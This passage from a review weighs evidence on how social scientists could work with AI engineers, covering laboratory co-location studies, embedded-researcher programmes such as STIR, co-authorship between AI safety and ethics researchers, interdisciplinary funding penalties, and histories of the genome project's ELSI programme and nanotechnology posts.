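Reviewers scored applications from same-room pairs about the same as other applications, so the sessions changed who worked together but had no visible effect on the proposals' quality. Boudreau and colleagues did not look at what the pairs later published.

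### Years as neighbours in Paris

Builders had used asbestos throughout the Jussieu university campus, and France banned it from public buildings after a 1996 report on its cancer risks. From 1997 a separate public body removed the asbestos section by section. Laboratories had to move, often at short notice, and researchers had little say in where they went.

Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, used 39,527 papers from 1980 to 2010 to study how the laboratory moves affected joint research. The moves put 383 pairs of laboratories in the same building and separated 248 pairs. He compared each pair before and after its move, allowing for campus-wide changes in the same years.

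Sharing a building raised the chance that two laboratories would publish together in a given year by about 1.5 percentage points. Catalini describes this as an increase of 3.5 times, because only 0.4 per cent of pairs published together in a typical year. Where he knew which floor people worked on, sharing a floor roughly doubled the effect.

Laboratories were not assigned their new locations by lottery, so an influential one might have bargained for a particular spot. But joint papers did not start to rise before the move, as they should have if laboratories had been moving towards partners they already wanted. There was little change until two years or more after the move. Some of that delay is presumably the time it takes to do research and publish it.

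Catalini also split the pairs by how much their keywords, or the papers they cited, had overlapped before the moves. The effect appeared among laboratories with little overlap, but was small and not clearly different from zero among those with a lot. His explanation is that researchers in similar laboratories already read each other's papers and meet at conferences, while those in dissimilar ones don't know what the others have to offer. But the effect for dissimilar laboratories is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the estimates are too imprecise to establish that the two groups differ. "Dissimilar" here also means something like a chemist and a physicist, who are much closer in field than a machine learning engineer and an ethicist.

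The Harvard session helped people in the same area, while the Paris moves seem to have helped people in different ones. The amount of time people spent together might explain the difference. Two neurologists can spot a joint project in ninety minutes, but people who first have to learn each other's vocabulary may need years of regular contact. The difference could also be chance, since both results rest on small numbers of collaborations. If time is the reason, an AI company is unlikely to gain much from an occasional mixer for economists and engineers.

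The two-year wait is less of a concern for an embedded or joint team, because a manager can give a psychologist and an engineer a shared task on the first day. The researchers in the laboratories Catalini studied had to find their own reasons to work together.

### What happened when neighbours separated

Separating two laboratories had no clear effect on how often they published together. This is encouraging for rotation between a technical team and a separate unit, because people who have learned what each other can do may be able to keep working together through meetings and calls.

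However, separated pairs produced fewer papers in the most-cited quarter of their field, while pairs that had come together produced more. Catalini thinks that distance makes it harder for people to work together even after they have found each other. Laboratories with similar keywords also seemed to collaborate less after separation, though this result was again significant only at the 10 per cent level.

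After five or more years in the same building, two laboratories were also 20 per cent more similar in the papers they cited, even when Catalini excluded papers they had written together. They became less similar after they were separated. He quotes the economist Robert Solow, who had expected to spend his career on statistics and probability models but moved towards mainstream economics because his office was near Paul Samuelson's.

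An embedded psychologist would probably drift toward the engineers' literature in the same way. This should make the engineers more likely to use the psychologist's work, because someone who reads what they read will ask questions they can use, but the psychologist may lose some independence.

Moving people closer to one group also moves them away from others. During the relocations, the share of a laboratory's on-campus co-authorships that came from neighbouring laboratories rose by about 1.6 percentage points, while the share from laboratories elsewhere on campus fell by about 3.7. The share from work within single laboratories rose to make up the difference. Catalini suspects that the new neighbours were worse matches than those the laboratories would have chosen. These campus-wide figures are descriptive, and other changes in the same years could explain them, but they are a reason to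 ask which colleagues an embedded social scientist will have less contact with.

### Twelve weeks in someone else's laboratory

Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), a project led by Erik Fisher at Arizona State University, placed researchers from the social sciences and humanities in laboratories for about twelve weeks at a time to study whether they could change what a laboratory does. Joint grants and papers are evidence that people worked together, but not of this kind of influence.

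*STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2012), the project's annual report, describes a core group of ten doctoral students from political science, philosophy, anthropology, management and other fields. Each student worked in two laboratories that did similar research in different places, for a total of twenty studies. One student compared physics laboratories in the United States and China. Fisher had developed the method in a 33-month study, and one aim of the project was to find out whether a much shorter visit could work.

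The method is called midstream modulation, where "midstream" means while the research is under way. The student watches how the laboratory makes decisions, shares these observations with its members, and then watches for changes. The main tool is a set of questions that the student and a laboratory member repeatedly go through together about whatever the member is working on. The project's grant summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes conversations about the goals of the research, the problems that had come up, what the researchers could do differently, and whom the work might affect. The laboratory's researchers decided whether to act on any of it.

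The first difficulty was often that researchers saw no decision to discuss. The director of a genetics laboratory told Shannon Conley, a political scientist, "We don't really make decisions around here." Later, at the end of one round of questions, someone in the same study said, "I guess this really is a decision!" In another laboratory, a researcher told the philosopher Antonio Calleja-López that there were no politics in his work. When asked about a technical diagram he had drawn, he pointed to one place where there were politics, then another, and concluded that politics was everywhere.

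The same conversation could happen in an AI company. In an invented example, an engineer has hired online workers to rate a model's medical answers, and sees nothing to decide because her team always does this. A visiting psychologist asks what the ratings are for, and the engineer says they will teach the model to give answers that patients can rely on. Asked what problems have come up, she says the raters keep disagreeing about drug doses. The psychologist asks what she could do differently, and she says she could pay nurses to rate those answers or leave them out of the training data. They then discuss whom the choice might affect, which is mostly patients on unusual doses, because the online workers are least able to check the answers those patients get. The engineer now knows she has a choice, though she may still decide that nurses cost too much.

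The visitor in this method asks questions and has no vote. Fisher and Guston call their students "embedded", but the students didn't join the laboratory's staff or take on its projects, so their role was closer to that of a liaison visiting from a separate unit than to embedding as defined here.

### What the visits changed

In *What happens in the Lab*, Schuurbiers (2011) reports two of these studies, which he carried out among biologists and biotechnologists in the Netherlands and the United States. According to Fisher and Guston, he found both first-order learning, in which people think about how to do their work better while taking its aims for granted, and second-order learning, in which they start to question the values behind the work. Some participants noticed that their stated views on the role of science in society were inconsistent. One suggested making such conversations part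 of every doctoral project.

In *Lab Work Goes Social, and Vice Versa*, a commentary on Schuurbiers' study, Wynne (2011) treats midstream modulation as a form of public engagement with science. From that point of view, getting a biologist to think harder about society is a good result in itself. Uptake also requires a change in the work that someone can trace to the visit, such as a different chemical, procedure or research question. STIR's researchers claim that some laboratories changed their practices and research direction, but the evidence of learning is mostly things people said or small signs of interest. In one British laboratory, for example, members stuck a visitor's flip chart about theories of knowledge on the wall to remind themselves that there are different ways of thinking.

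The people who judged these changes had also brought them about. The students assessed their own visits. Fisher wrote the protocol, mentored all ten students, served on some of their thesis committees, and reported the findings with Guston. They may well have been right about what they saw, but none of them had an obvious reason to look for failures. Laboratory members who got on well with a student for three months may also have been generous when asked what they learned. And the laboratories had agreed to take part, so they were probably more open to the visits than most.

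Comparing the paired laboratories can show whether the same method works differently in, say, China and the United States. But both laboratories in each pair received a visit, so the comparison can't show what would have happened without one.

STIR's more convincing lesson is that visitors have to learn some of their hosts' science. Christine Luk took a graduate physics course taught by the director of the laboratory she was studying, and met the director every week. Conley began with little knowledge of genetics but became good enough at copying DNA to impress her hosts. Fisher and Guston say this won the hosts' trust and let her ask deeper questions. Several laboratories had been wary at first because they expected visitors to enforce "ethics". A social scientist who joins an AI team may meet the same suspicion, and learning to run the team's experiments could be a good way to overcome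 it, though it would take up a large part of a twelve-week visit.

Most of these laboratories were in universities. Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer (2013) tried midstream modulation in the biotechnology industry, where it had rarely been used. They tested whether regular meetings with an "embedded humanist" could get researchers to include social and ethical aspects in their daily work. A company is a more relevant setting for understanding AI developers, because its researchers have product deadlines and an awkward answer to "what could you do differently?" may cost their employer money.

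### Handing a design to people who don't build models

STIR relied on conversation. In *AI LEGO*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined how far a well-designed document could replace it. They first interviewed eight people who worked on AI products, and five described breakdowns when engineers passed a plan to colleagues in non-technical roles. The plans were too technical or too scattered for those colleagues to see the risks, and some of these colleagues depended on the engineers to interpret everything.

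The researchers then built a web tool, also called AI LEGO. An engineer fills in a block for each stage of development, from defining the problem to collecting feedback, and each block has a prompt for the relevant choices. A colleague then reviews the blocks with a checklist. It includes the question of whether the problem is ethical to work on, so the colleague can challenge the plan's purpose as well as its details. In the full version, a language model also invents people the system might affect and describes their concerns.

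To test it, Wu and colleagues recruited 18 practitioners and randomly assigned them to six teams, each with an AI developer, a product manager and a designer. The developer wrote three plans for systems based on real AI incidents, using a different tool for each. The manager and the designer then separately looked for choices in the plans that could cause harm. Every team used all three tools, in varying order, so the researchers could compare the tools within each team.

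| | Google Docs with a standard table of harms | AI LEGO without invented people | Full AI LEGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of problems found | 1.9 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| Median likelihood of the harm, out of 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.25 |

The harms that people found with AI LEGO were also rated more likely to occur, though not more severe. This counts against the possibility that more prompts simply led people to write down more trivial worries. Two of AI LEGO's creators gave the ratings, but they didn't know which tool people had used to find each harm.

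Reviewers often complained of jargon and inconsistent structure in the Google Docs plans, but none made these complaints about AI LEGO. One designer said that without the tool they would have needed to ask the developer several questions. A few people still preferred the freedom of a blank document, and two designers worried that the invented people might not reflect real ones.

It's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the handover. AI LEGO changed both the engineer's plan and the questions reviewers had to answer, so they may have done better because they understood the plan or because they had a better checklist. A version that gave reviewers the checklist with an ordinary plan would have helped separate these two explanations.

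If clearer plans explain the result, it favours separate units, because a good document can reduce the interdependence that, in Allen's model, justifies sitting beside the engineers. But the study was an easier test than real work would be. The reviewers were product managers and designers, who routinely work with engineers, rather than political scientists or ethicists. The team members didn't know each other and took part in separate one-hour video calls. Nobody built the systems afterwards, so the study can't show whether a developer with a deadline would have changed anything in response.

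### Could someone test a permanent post?

A permanent post differs from all of these in ways that could matter a lot. The social scientist has a manager who decides on their promotion, so asking awkward questions is riskier for them than for a visitor who leaves after twelve weeks. The social scientist also has years to earn the engineers' trust, or to stop challenging them. None of the four designs could detect a gradual loss of independence or show whether the post survives a change of leadership.

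A direct experiment would need more teams than most organisations have. Suppose that 30 per cent of teams would change an important training decision in a given year without a social scientist, and 60 per cent would with one. An experiment would need about forty teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even this very large effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The invented laboratory, with its five teams, would be far too small.

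Several organisations could pool their teams in one experiment, though they would have to agree on what counts as a changed decision. A single laboratory that already plans to hire social scientists over two or three years can run a smaller experiment by drawing lots to decide which teams get theirs first. Someone who had no part in the placements can then judge what changed.

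## What publication and grant records show about work across disciplines

Publication and grant records cover thousands of researchers over many years, far more than any experiment on placement is likely to. But these researchers were not assigned to work together at random, so those who cross disciplines may have differed from the rest to begin with. The records can still show how common work across disciplines is and what tends to happen to the people who do it.

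### Safety papers and ethics papers

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined how often AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers write papers together. Safety here means technical problems such as keeping very capable systems under control, and ethics means fairness, accountability and the harm that AI already does.

They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that used at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". A language model then removed papers that were about other topics, which left 6,442.

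Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by the number of all keywords it matched. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scored 0.75. Papers that scored 1 were classed as pure safety, those that scored 0 as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. There were 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and only 609 mixed ones. They scored each author in the same way, using all of that person's papers together, and excluded anyone with only one paper, which left a network of 4,564 people.

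Homophily is the tendency to associate with people like oneself, measured here as the share of co-authorship links that join two people on the same side of the divide. That share was 83.1 per cent. The published figures imply that it would be about half by chance, so this looks like strong evidence of two separate communities.

Some of the excess in same-side links comes from how the study labels authors, though. An author's label depends on their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper. If an engineer and an ethicist write a paper together that contains only safety keywords, the study becomes more likely to count both as safety researchers. It would therefore find more same-side links than chance predicts even if people chose their co-authors at random.

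The labels also hide the fact that just over half of the 4,564 authors had worked on both subjects. Someone who has written only safety papers can't share a paper with someone who has written only ethics papers, because that paper would have to be both. Every link between the two groups must therefore involve someone who has worked on both subjects but whom the study counted on one side. Roytburg and Miller overstate their finding when they describe the 83.1 per cent as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics.

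Their second measure avoids the problem with shared labels. It links two papers if they have an author in common, and labels each paper by its own words. Of these links, 71.2 per cent joined papers on the same side, against about 52 per cent expected by chance. So the divide is real, but more than a quarter of these links crossed it.

### Dependence on a few authors

If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Chloe, the shortest path from Ana to Chloe runs through Ben. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest paths between safety authors and ethics authors, and counted how many ran through the people with the most co-authors. The top 5 per cent, around 230 people, were on 88.1 per cent of the paths. (The paper's abstract attributes this to 5 per cent of papers, but the results are for authors.)

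Any network with a few very prolific members would show a somewhat similar pattern. To see how much of the pattern was specific to safety and ethics, Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. In a separate test, they randomly rewired the links between authors while keeping each author's number of co-authors the same.

| Share of safety–ethics paths that run through | Actual network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
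|---|---|---|---|
| Best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

Shuffling the labels hardly changes the figure for the top 5 per cent. The network depends on a few people, but this has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics. A professor with her name on thirty papers will be on many paths, even if she has never explained one group's ideas to the other.

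Roytburg and Miller then removed the best-connected authors. Without the top 100, homophily rose from 83.1 to 85.8 per cent. Without the top 400, about 9 per cent of all authors, it reached 90.7 per cent, so the share of links crossing the divide had nearly halved. They call these connections extremely fragile, which seems fair for the loss of 400 people but exaggerated for the loss of 100.

Their figures on distance are even weaker evidence. Only 16.9 per cent of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author could reach each other in five steps, against 21.5 per cent expected with random labels. But only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics authors could do so, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

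### Where the social scientists are in these figures

"Ethics" here does not mean "social science". The ethics keywords include deepfakes, privacy and hate speech, which many computer scientists study without a social scientist as co-author. The safety keywords include "human feedback" and "scalable oversight", so a psychologist who tests how people judge AI debates would probably count as a safety researcher. So the work that Irving and Askell called for could be thriving without adding any links between ethics and safety.

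Keywords are a crude way to sort papers. For example, "transparency" counts as an ethics keyword, but "AI transparency" counts as a safety one. When Roytburg and Miller tried the keywords on 225 papers whose subjects they already knew, the false-positive rate was 41 per cent for safety and 56 per cent for ethics. The language model removed many of these errors, and two human annotators each agreed with more than 90 per cent of a sample of its decisions. But the model decided only whether a paper belonged in the collection, and keyword counts still determined where the paper fell between safety and ethics.

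The collection also leaves out preprints, journals and companies' technical reports. Social scientists often publish in journals, and AI developers often publish their own reports, so it probably misses much of what social scientists at developers write. A joint paper can come from a joint team, a liaison's visit, or two friends at different universities, and a list of authors doesn't show who shares a manager or a room.

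### What it costs to work across universities

Grant records give more detail on how a collaboration was organised. Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, studied 491 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects that involved more universities produced fewer results, such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students. They also did less to coordinate their work, and a statistical analysis suggested that this was why they produced less. Dividing responsibility for tasks and passing knowledge between investigators were especially good predictors of results.

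Projects with many universities may also have attempted harder things, so better coordination might not recover the whole loss. Still, the two practices take little effort, and a joint team could adopt both in its first week. For a debate experiment, the team would write down who decides what, and the psychologist and the engineer would explain their choices to each other before the first trial.

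*Collaborative Dynamics of Distributed Science Teams* (2010), a set of slides that summarises the study, lists some problems that distance causes. People talk informally less often, know less about what the others are doing, wait longer for each other and misunderstand each other more. The slides also cover differences between institutions, such as which journals count, whose name comes first on a paper and what kind of work earns promotion. A psychologist and an engineer may disagree about all of these even if the same company employs them both. If a university employs the psychologist and a company hosts her, they also have to deal with the distance between institutions.

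These results can't show whether crossing disciplines is harder than crossing institutions, because they concern the number of universities in a project. Records of individual proposals and careers show the disadvantages of crossing disciplines more clearly.

### Grant proposals in Australia

*Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) covers all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's main scheme for basic research between 2010 and 2014, including the rejected ones, which funders rarely release. Applicants had to choose from 1,238 research fields and say what percentage of the project belonged to each.

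The council arranges its fields in a tree, with evolutionary biology, for example, on the biology branch. Bromham and colleagues used a measure of species diversity from ecology, treating fields on distant branches like distantly related species. A proposal in a single field scores 0. The score rises towards 1 as the fields become more distant and their shares more equal, so a project by biologists and artists scores higher than one by biochemists and geneticists.

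With *d* as this score, their fitted chance of funding is

1 / (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403*d*)).

The estimated chance of funding is 20.5 per cent for a proposal in one field, about 17.4 per cent for one halfway up the scale, and 14.7 per cent for one with the maximum score for mixing fields. The pattern held in nearly every field and after Bromham and colleagues allowed for the type of university. Proposals with more investigators did slightly better, so the disadvantage seems to come from mixing subjects rather than from team size.

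Reviewers may be to blame, because psychologists may not be able to judge the machine learning in a proposal and engineers may not see why the psychology is difficult. Bammer (2016), in *Is Peer Review an Achilles Heel for Interdisciplinary Work?*, asks whether interdisciplinary proposals lack competent review. But Bromham and colleagues had no independent measure of quality, and they accept that the mixed proposals may have been less focused or worse on average.

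The title of a later paper, *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better long-term funding performance*, seems to contradict the Australian result, but both could be true. A researcher might lose more competitions and still raise more money over a career, for instance by winning larger grants or applying to more funders.

### Fewer papers and more citations

The best evidence on output is in *Prominent but Less Productive* (Leahey, Beckman and Stanko, 2015), a draft of an article later published in *Administrative Science Quarterly*. Leahey and her colleagues followed 854 researchers at 52 American research centres with links to industry, who together had written about 32,000 articles. Most worked in science or engineering, and some were social scientists.

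They measured how interdisciplinary an article was from its references:

*D* = 1 − Σ *s*ᵢⱼ*p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of references in field *i*, and *s*ᵢⱼ is how similar fields *i* and *j* are, judged by how often other papers cite them together. The sum runs over every pair of fields, including each field with itself. If the references divide equally between two fields, *D* comes to (1 − *s*)/2. With an invented similarity of 0.8 for chemical and civil engineering, that is 0.1. With 0.1 for chemical engineering and anthropology, it is 0.45.

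A researcher at the 80th percentile for interdisciplinarity published 24 articles over a career and had 297 citations, compared with 26 articles and 253 citations for one at the 20th percentile. Citations to interdisciplinary articles also varied more, so these researchers had more highly cited articles and more that were rarely cited. The same people published less in years when their work was more interdisciplinary, so the gap in output does not arise only because less productive people choose this kind of work.

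Two fewer articles over a whole career is a small loss, but it could matter more to someone on a three-year contract, who needs papers before the citations build up. Researchers who drew on many fields published less only when the fields were dissimilar, and psychology and machine learning are further apart than two kinds of engineering. But the drop in output more or less disappeared in fields where such work was already common, such as the life sciences.

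Leahey and colleagues looked for the cause and found little sign of it in peer review. Among 711 articles in two journals, the more interdisciplinary ones didn't take longer to get through review. Those articles had all been accepted, so they can't show how many the journals rejected. But among working papers by the same researchers, those that journals eventually published tended to be more interdisciplinary than those that stayed unpublished. This is consistent with the suspicion about grant reviewers, because a journal editor can pick referees to suit one paper, while a grant panel must rank very different projects against each other.

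The delay seems to come earlier. Leahey (2017), in *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity*, attributes most of it to planning, coordinating and doing the research. In a survey covering only 68 papers, members of interdisciplinary teams reported somewhat less clear communication, but the result was borderline.

Working with the same people again reduced the penalty, but joining a research centre did not. This suggests that a shared affiliation does little until people have worked together. The first result may partly reflect selection, because collaborators who got on badly probably never wrote a second paper.

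*Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines* (2025) suggests that interdisciplinary researchers may face a different disadvantage at the start of their careers. A psychologist who joins an AI developer straight after an interdisciplinary doctorate may therefore find it harder to return to a leading psychology department, even if the work was good.

### What the records imply for each arrangement

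An embedded social scientist has trained in one field and works in another. Leahey and colleagues found that American academics in this position reported fewer publications in a 2003 survey. A laboratory that promotes people for their papers should allow for this. It should also keep the social scientist with the same engineers for more than one project, since the first is likely to be the slowest. Rotations of a few months are therefore probably too short, at least when the aim is joint research.

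Researchers may be able to reduce the harm to their careers by writing separate papers for separate fields. In the same records, people who did this published no less than others, and perhaps more, though this may be partly because prolific people have more chances to try several fields. An embedded psychologist could write some papers for psychologists and contribute to the engineers' papers the rest of the time, rather than trying to satisfy both groups in every paper.

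The **joint** arrangement is the most exposed, because its purpose is to combine distant fields in one piece of work. Leahey and colleagues cite a study by Biancani and colleagues (2014) in which Stanford professors became less productive after taking joint appointments. A joint team should expect a slow first year, and its funder would be unwise to judge it then by the number of papers it has produced. If the work is good, its citations may eventually make up for the slow start.

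In a **separate unit**, social scientists can write for their own discipline and avoid most of the delay. A university unit that proposes work with engineers in open grant competitions faces the disadvantage that Bromham and colleagues measured, but a unit on a company's payroll does not. Either kind of unit may rely on one or two people to keep it in touch with the technical teams. Appointing a second liaison is a sensible precaution, although the co-authorship network is only a loose guide to what happens when such people leave.

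These studies count only published work and grant applications. They leave out work such as a psychologist rewriting the instructions for a model's human raters or talking an engineer out of a bad experiment. Suppose an embedded psychologist changes six training decisions in a year and publishes nothing, while a separate unit publishes six papers that no engineer reads. The unit would look far more successful in the publication records, although engineers used only the psychologist's work.

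Researchers' independence is just as hard to judge from publication records, because a company that stops its researchers from publishing unwelcome findings will have a record much like that of a company whose researchers made no such findings.

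## Case histories from other sciences

The history of a single project sometimes shows who overruled whom, or why a social scientist left, which publication records rarely do. Three large American projects, in genetics, nanotechnology and synthetic biology, had to include research on their own effects on society, and each roughly followed one of the three arrangements.

### The genome project's fixed share

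The Human Genome Project mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. The original plan was for fifteen years and about $3 billion, according to the National Academies' *Society's Choices* (1995). The two American agencies in charge, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy, also paid university researchers to study the project's ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI).

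At a press conference in October 1988, James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure and the Human Genome Project's first director at NIH, announced that part of the project's budget would go to studying its effects on society (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022, *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*). Eugenics had already led to forced sterilisation in the United States and helped inspire the Holocaust, and employers and insurers might use genetic tests against people. Even so, Jean McEwen, who directed the resulting programme at the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), later said that it began "almost as an afterthought".

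NIH first set aside 3 per cent of its genome budget for research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI), and raised the share to 5 per cent in 1991. The Department of Energy had set nothing aside until a 1989 hearing, when Al Gore, then a senator, told one of its officials that the money would signal how serious the department was. The department then committed 3 per cent. In 1993 Congress required NIH to spend at least 5 per cent. A fixed share grows with the science budget, and NIH's ELSI spending rose from $1.57 million in 1990 to about $22 million in 2020, not adjusted for inflation.

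The programme had two parts, which fared very differently. One gave grants to researchers, who proposed their own projects and worked at their own universities. The other was a working group of experts in law, ethics, genetics and medicine. It steered the grants, ran task forces on subjects such as privacy and insurance, and drew up policy options. The group's first chair was Nancy Wexler, a clinical psychologist.

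Early in 1996 Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson, vetoed a plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics. Lori Andrews, the law professor who then chaired the working group, resigned in protest and accused the genome centre of interfering with the group's budget and public positions. She also complained that Collins had given a genome scientist a vote in the group without asking its members. Collins denied that he had stopped the group from expressing opinions, but said it needed "some limits to its autonomy because it is not a free-standing commission." The sociologist Troy Duster, who stood in for Andrews, wanted the group to be independent of the genome centre. He also asked why the money shouldn't be split 50:50 between sequencing and its social consequences.

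Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy commissioned an outside review. It concluded that the group's remit was too broad for one body, and proposed one committee to coordinate the grants and another, in the health secretary's office, to advise on genetics policy. The remaining members resigned, and by 1997 the working group no longer existed. The advisory groups that followed mostly reviewed the grants and suggested priorities.

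Dolan and colleagues leave open whether Collins wanted to get rid of a troublesome group. They also offer a kinder reading, in which the policy work moved to other bodies, including a committee on genetic testing that the health secretary chartered in 1998. On either reading, the 5 per cent rule protected the grants but didn't give anyone the right to publish a book the director didn't want.

### Did the grants change anything?

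By September 1991, NIH's ELSI programme had funded 25 research grants and ten national conferences, and ELSI researchers have since written thousands of articles and books. Critics usually complain that little of this work reached the people making decisions.

The Scientist's *Genome Project Ethics Office Is Achieving New Prominence In National Policy Debates* reports that some critics, including scientists and members of Congress, wanted more for the money the programme had spent, about $20 million by then. In *Scientists Struggling With Concerns Raised By Genome Project Progress*, Benowitz reports that Paul Billings of Stanford thought it had fallen short in creating a "regulatory arena".

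Others suspected that nobody had meant the ELSI programme to succeed. Andrews reported that Watson once said, "I wanted a group that would talk and talk and never get anything done". This is hearsay from someone who had left the programme in anger, but other observers also thought that Watson saw the ELSI money as a political tax on the sequencing.

The programme's own advisers agreed with part of the criticism. In 2000 they wrote that some scientists were still "indifferent or even hostile" to ELSI research, and asked for more collaboration between scientists and ELSI researchers. Five years later another group of advisers listed integration with genome research as a persistent challenge. They added that a grant programme inside the federal government had no legal power to put effective policy recommendations to Congress or the nation. So the researchers wrote papers, but nobody was responsible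 for turning them into rules. Thomas Murray, a member of the working group, had warned in 1992 that people might let down their guard if they believed the programme could do more than it could.

Defenders of ELSI research can point to several changes in law. In 1992 a task force of the working group sent its recommendations on insurance to the White House, which put them into a health care bill. The bill failed, but a 1996 law barred insurers from treating a genetic risk as a pre-existing condition when the person had no disease. ELSI research also informed a federal advisory committee's report, which became part of the evidence when the Supreme Court ruled against patenting genes. Dolan and colleagues also credit the field with the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008.

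Within research, they list better consent forms for genomic studies, NIH's policies on sharing genomic data, and recommendations on telling participants their own results. These changed how scientists treat DNA donors and their data, but the list includes no change in what the genome project sequenced or how.

The defenders also think the critics are using the wrong measure. Before 1990 almost nothing had been written about the social effects of a new technology and what to do about them. Eric Juengst called the programme an "un-commission", meaning that it kept a community of scholars watching the science instead of one official panel. Dolan and colleagues agree with earlier researchers that it would be a mistake to demand that each programme directly affect policy. But they want funders to say clearly who is responsible for taking findings to policymakers, and to train and support the people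 who do it.

This is a good reply on policy, at least if one can wait. Sixteen years passed between the task force's recommendations and the 2008 law, and many other people must have worked on a law like that. The review doesn't try to work out how much credit the programme deserves, and Dolan, who works at a centre the programme funds, isn't a disinterested source. The critics have the stronger case on the laboratories, though the programme later paid for some ELSI studies inside large genomics projects.

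Other countries copied ELSI. The Dutch government earmarked 4 per cent of a €189 million genomics budget for similar research in 2001, and Norwegian research programmes set aside between 2 and 5 per cent. In the United States, though, the complaint that ELSI had too little power was one reason the next big project moved towards putting social scientists inside the laboratory.

### One social scientist at a nanotechnology facility

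Nanotechnology works with matter at the scale of about 1 to 100 billionths of a metre. A 2003 law required the American nanotechnology programme to integrate research on social and ethical concerns with technical work "insofar as possible", but did not specify who should do this or pay for it. One response was to hire social scientists at technical facilities.

Ana Viseu held such a post from 2004 to 2007 at the Cornell NanoScale Facility, which led a national network of about a dozen sites. *Caring for nanotechnology?* (Viseu, 2015) is the most detailed account of an embedded post in these three projects. The facility had about thirty full-time staff, an operating budget of over $5 million and a cleanroom with more than $100 million of equipment, which outside researchers could use. It paid her salary from a US National Science Foundation (NSF) grant. She had a desk there and went to the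 weekly staff meetings, but her direct supervisor was a professor in another department, first in science and technology studies and later in law.

The science studies department and the facility had different ideas of the job from the start. The department interviewed her about ethnography (observing a group closely over a long period) and discussed the chance to study how nanotechnology was made. At the facility, the director asked whether it was too early to study the social and ethical implications of nanotechnology, then asked her to name them. She said nobody could name them without research, and left sure that she hadn't got the job.

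At her first staff meeting, someone introduced her as the "ethics coordinator". She explained that she was a social scientist who wanted to study how the facility worked and develop new ways of working with its staff, and nobody asked a question.

She then spent three nights in the cleanroom learning to make very small structures, and by half past three one morning she was giving her teacher a reading list. Colleagues who had only nodded to her before began to congratulate her. The twelve-week laboratory visitors had also found that learning some of their hosts' science won the hosts' trust. But her teacher told her that the director was delighted and planned to report her cleanroom visit to the NSF as outreach, as if she were a member of the public who had come to learn.

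Her attempts to influence the facility went less well. She and her supervisor once sent 81 summer students two readings on the social side of laboratory work. The director told her he disliked them, and compared them to maths lessons that taught the language of mathematics instead of teaching that 2 plus 2 equals 4. Another time, when the staff were planning training videos for the equipment, partly to prevent accidents, she suggested asking its users what they found difficult. After a silence, a colleague said there were many problems with that, and the manager offered to consult the "accommodating" users, which would presumably have left out those having trouble.

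This last episode is probably the closest she came to changing a technical decision. Her proposal was inexpensive and relevant to safety, and it drew on a skill social scientists have. The staff may have had good reasons to turn it down, but they didn't give her any.

In 2005 she gave a talk that drew on her observations, including how people at the facility disagreed over what counts as contamination. It seemed to go well. At the next staff meeting the director remarked that she was writing everything down and that people should be careful what they said around her. He never told her to stop, but she thought his remark made her colleagues trust her less.

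The facility most wanted a website from her, with a database of publications on nanotechnology and society. She objected that other groups already kept better databases, but learned that this one was non-negotiable. It was easy to count and was always the main item about her work in the yearly reports to the NSF.

The facility doesn't seem to have thought badly of her, since it asked her to stay another six months when she left for a university post in Canada. Both the facility and the NSF refused to give her a copy of the grant proposal that had created her job.

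Viseu concludes that posts like hers are "designed to fail", because they ask social scientists to look after a technology without disturbing it. This resembles the service relation between disciplines, except that the facility didn't use most of what she could offer. She recommends teams instead of one or two people, funding that the host doesn't control, the power to decide what the team works on, and evaluation by other social scientists. She would also bring back something like the genome project's grants, but with more independence. She credits those grants with funding important critical work, and doubts that nanotechnology's social science produced as much.

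It is hard to know how much of her trouble came from being embedded, because she was also alone, junior and untenured, and she thinks being a woman in a mostly male workplace made it worse. The director's frustration was also reasonable, since his facility existed to serve its users and he had hired someone who wouldn't give him the list of issues he thought he was paying for. If both sides had agreed on a job description first, she might have had an easier three years, or she might have turned the job down.

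The director told her that ethics was a small part of the facility's work, which was why there was "only one of you and not 5 of you". Placing five social scientists on five separate teams, as in the invented laboratory, would put each of them in much the same position.

### SynBERC and the break with Paul Rabinow

The Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC) tried to avoid this by giving social science a place in its research programme. The centre joined laboratories at Berkeley, Stanford, Harvard and other universities that wanted to design living things from standard genetic parts. The NSF funded the centre and required work on ethics, security and social effects. From late 2006 this work was one of the centre's core lines of research, under the name Human Practices, and the Berkeley anthropologist Paul Rabinow led it.

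In *From Bio-Ethics to Human Practice*, Rabinow and Bennett argue that ethicists, anthropologists and biologists share a field of problems, so collaboration has to mean more than watching, advising or submitting to oversight. The *Rabinow lab* page on OpenWetWare lists inventing and sustaining this kind of collaboration as a main goal of his group.

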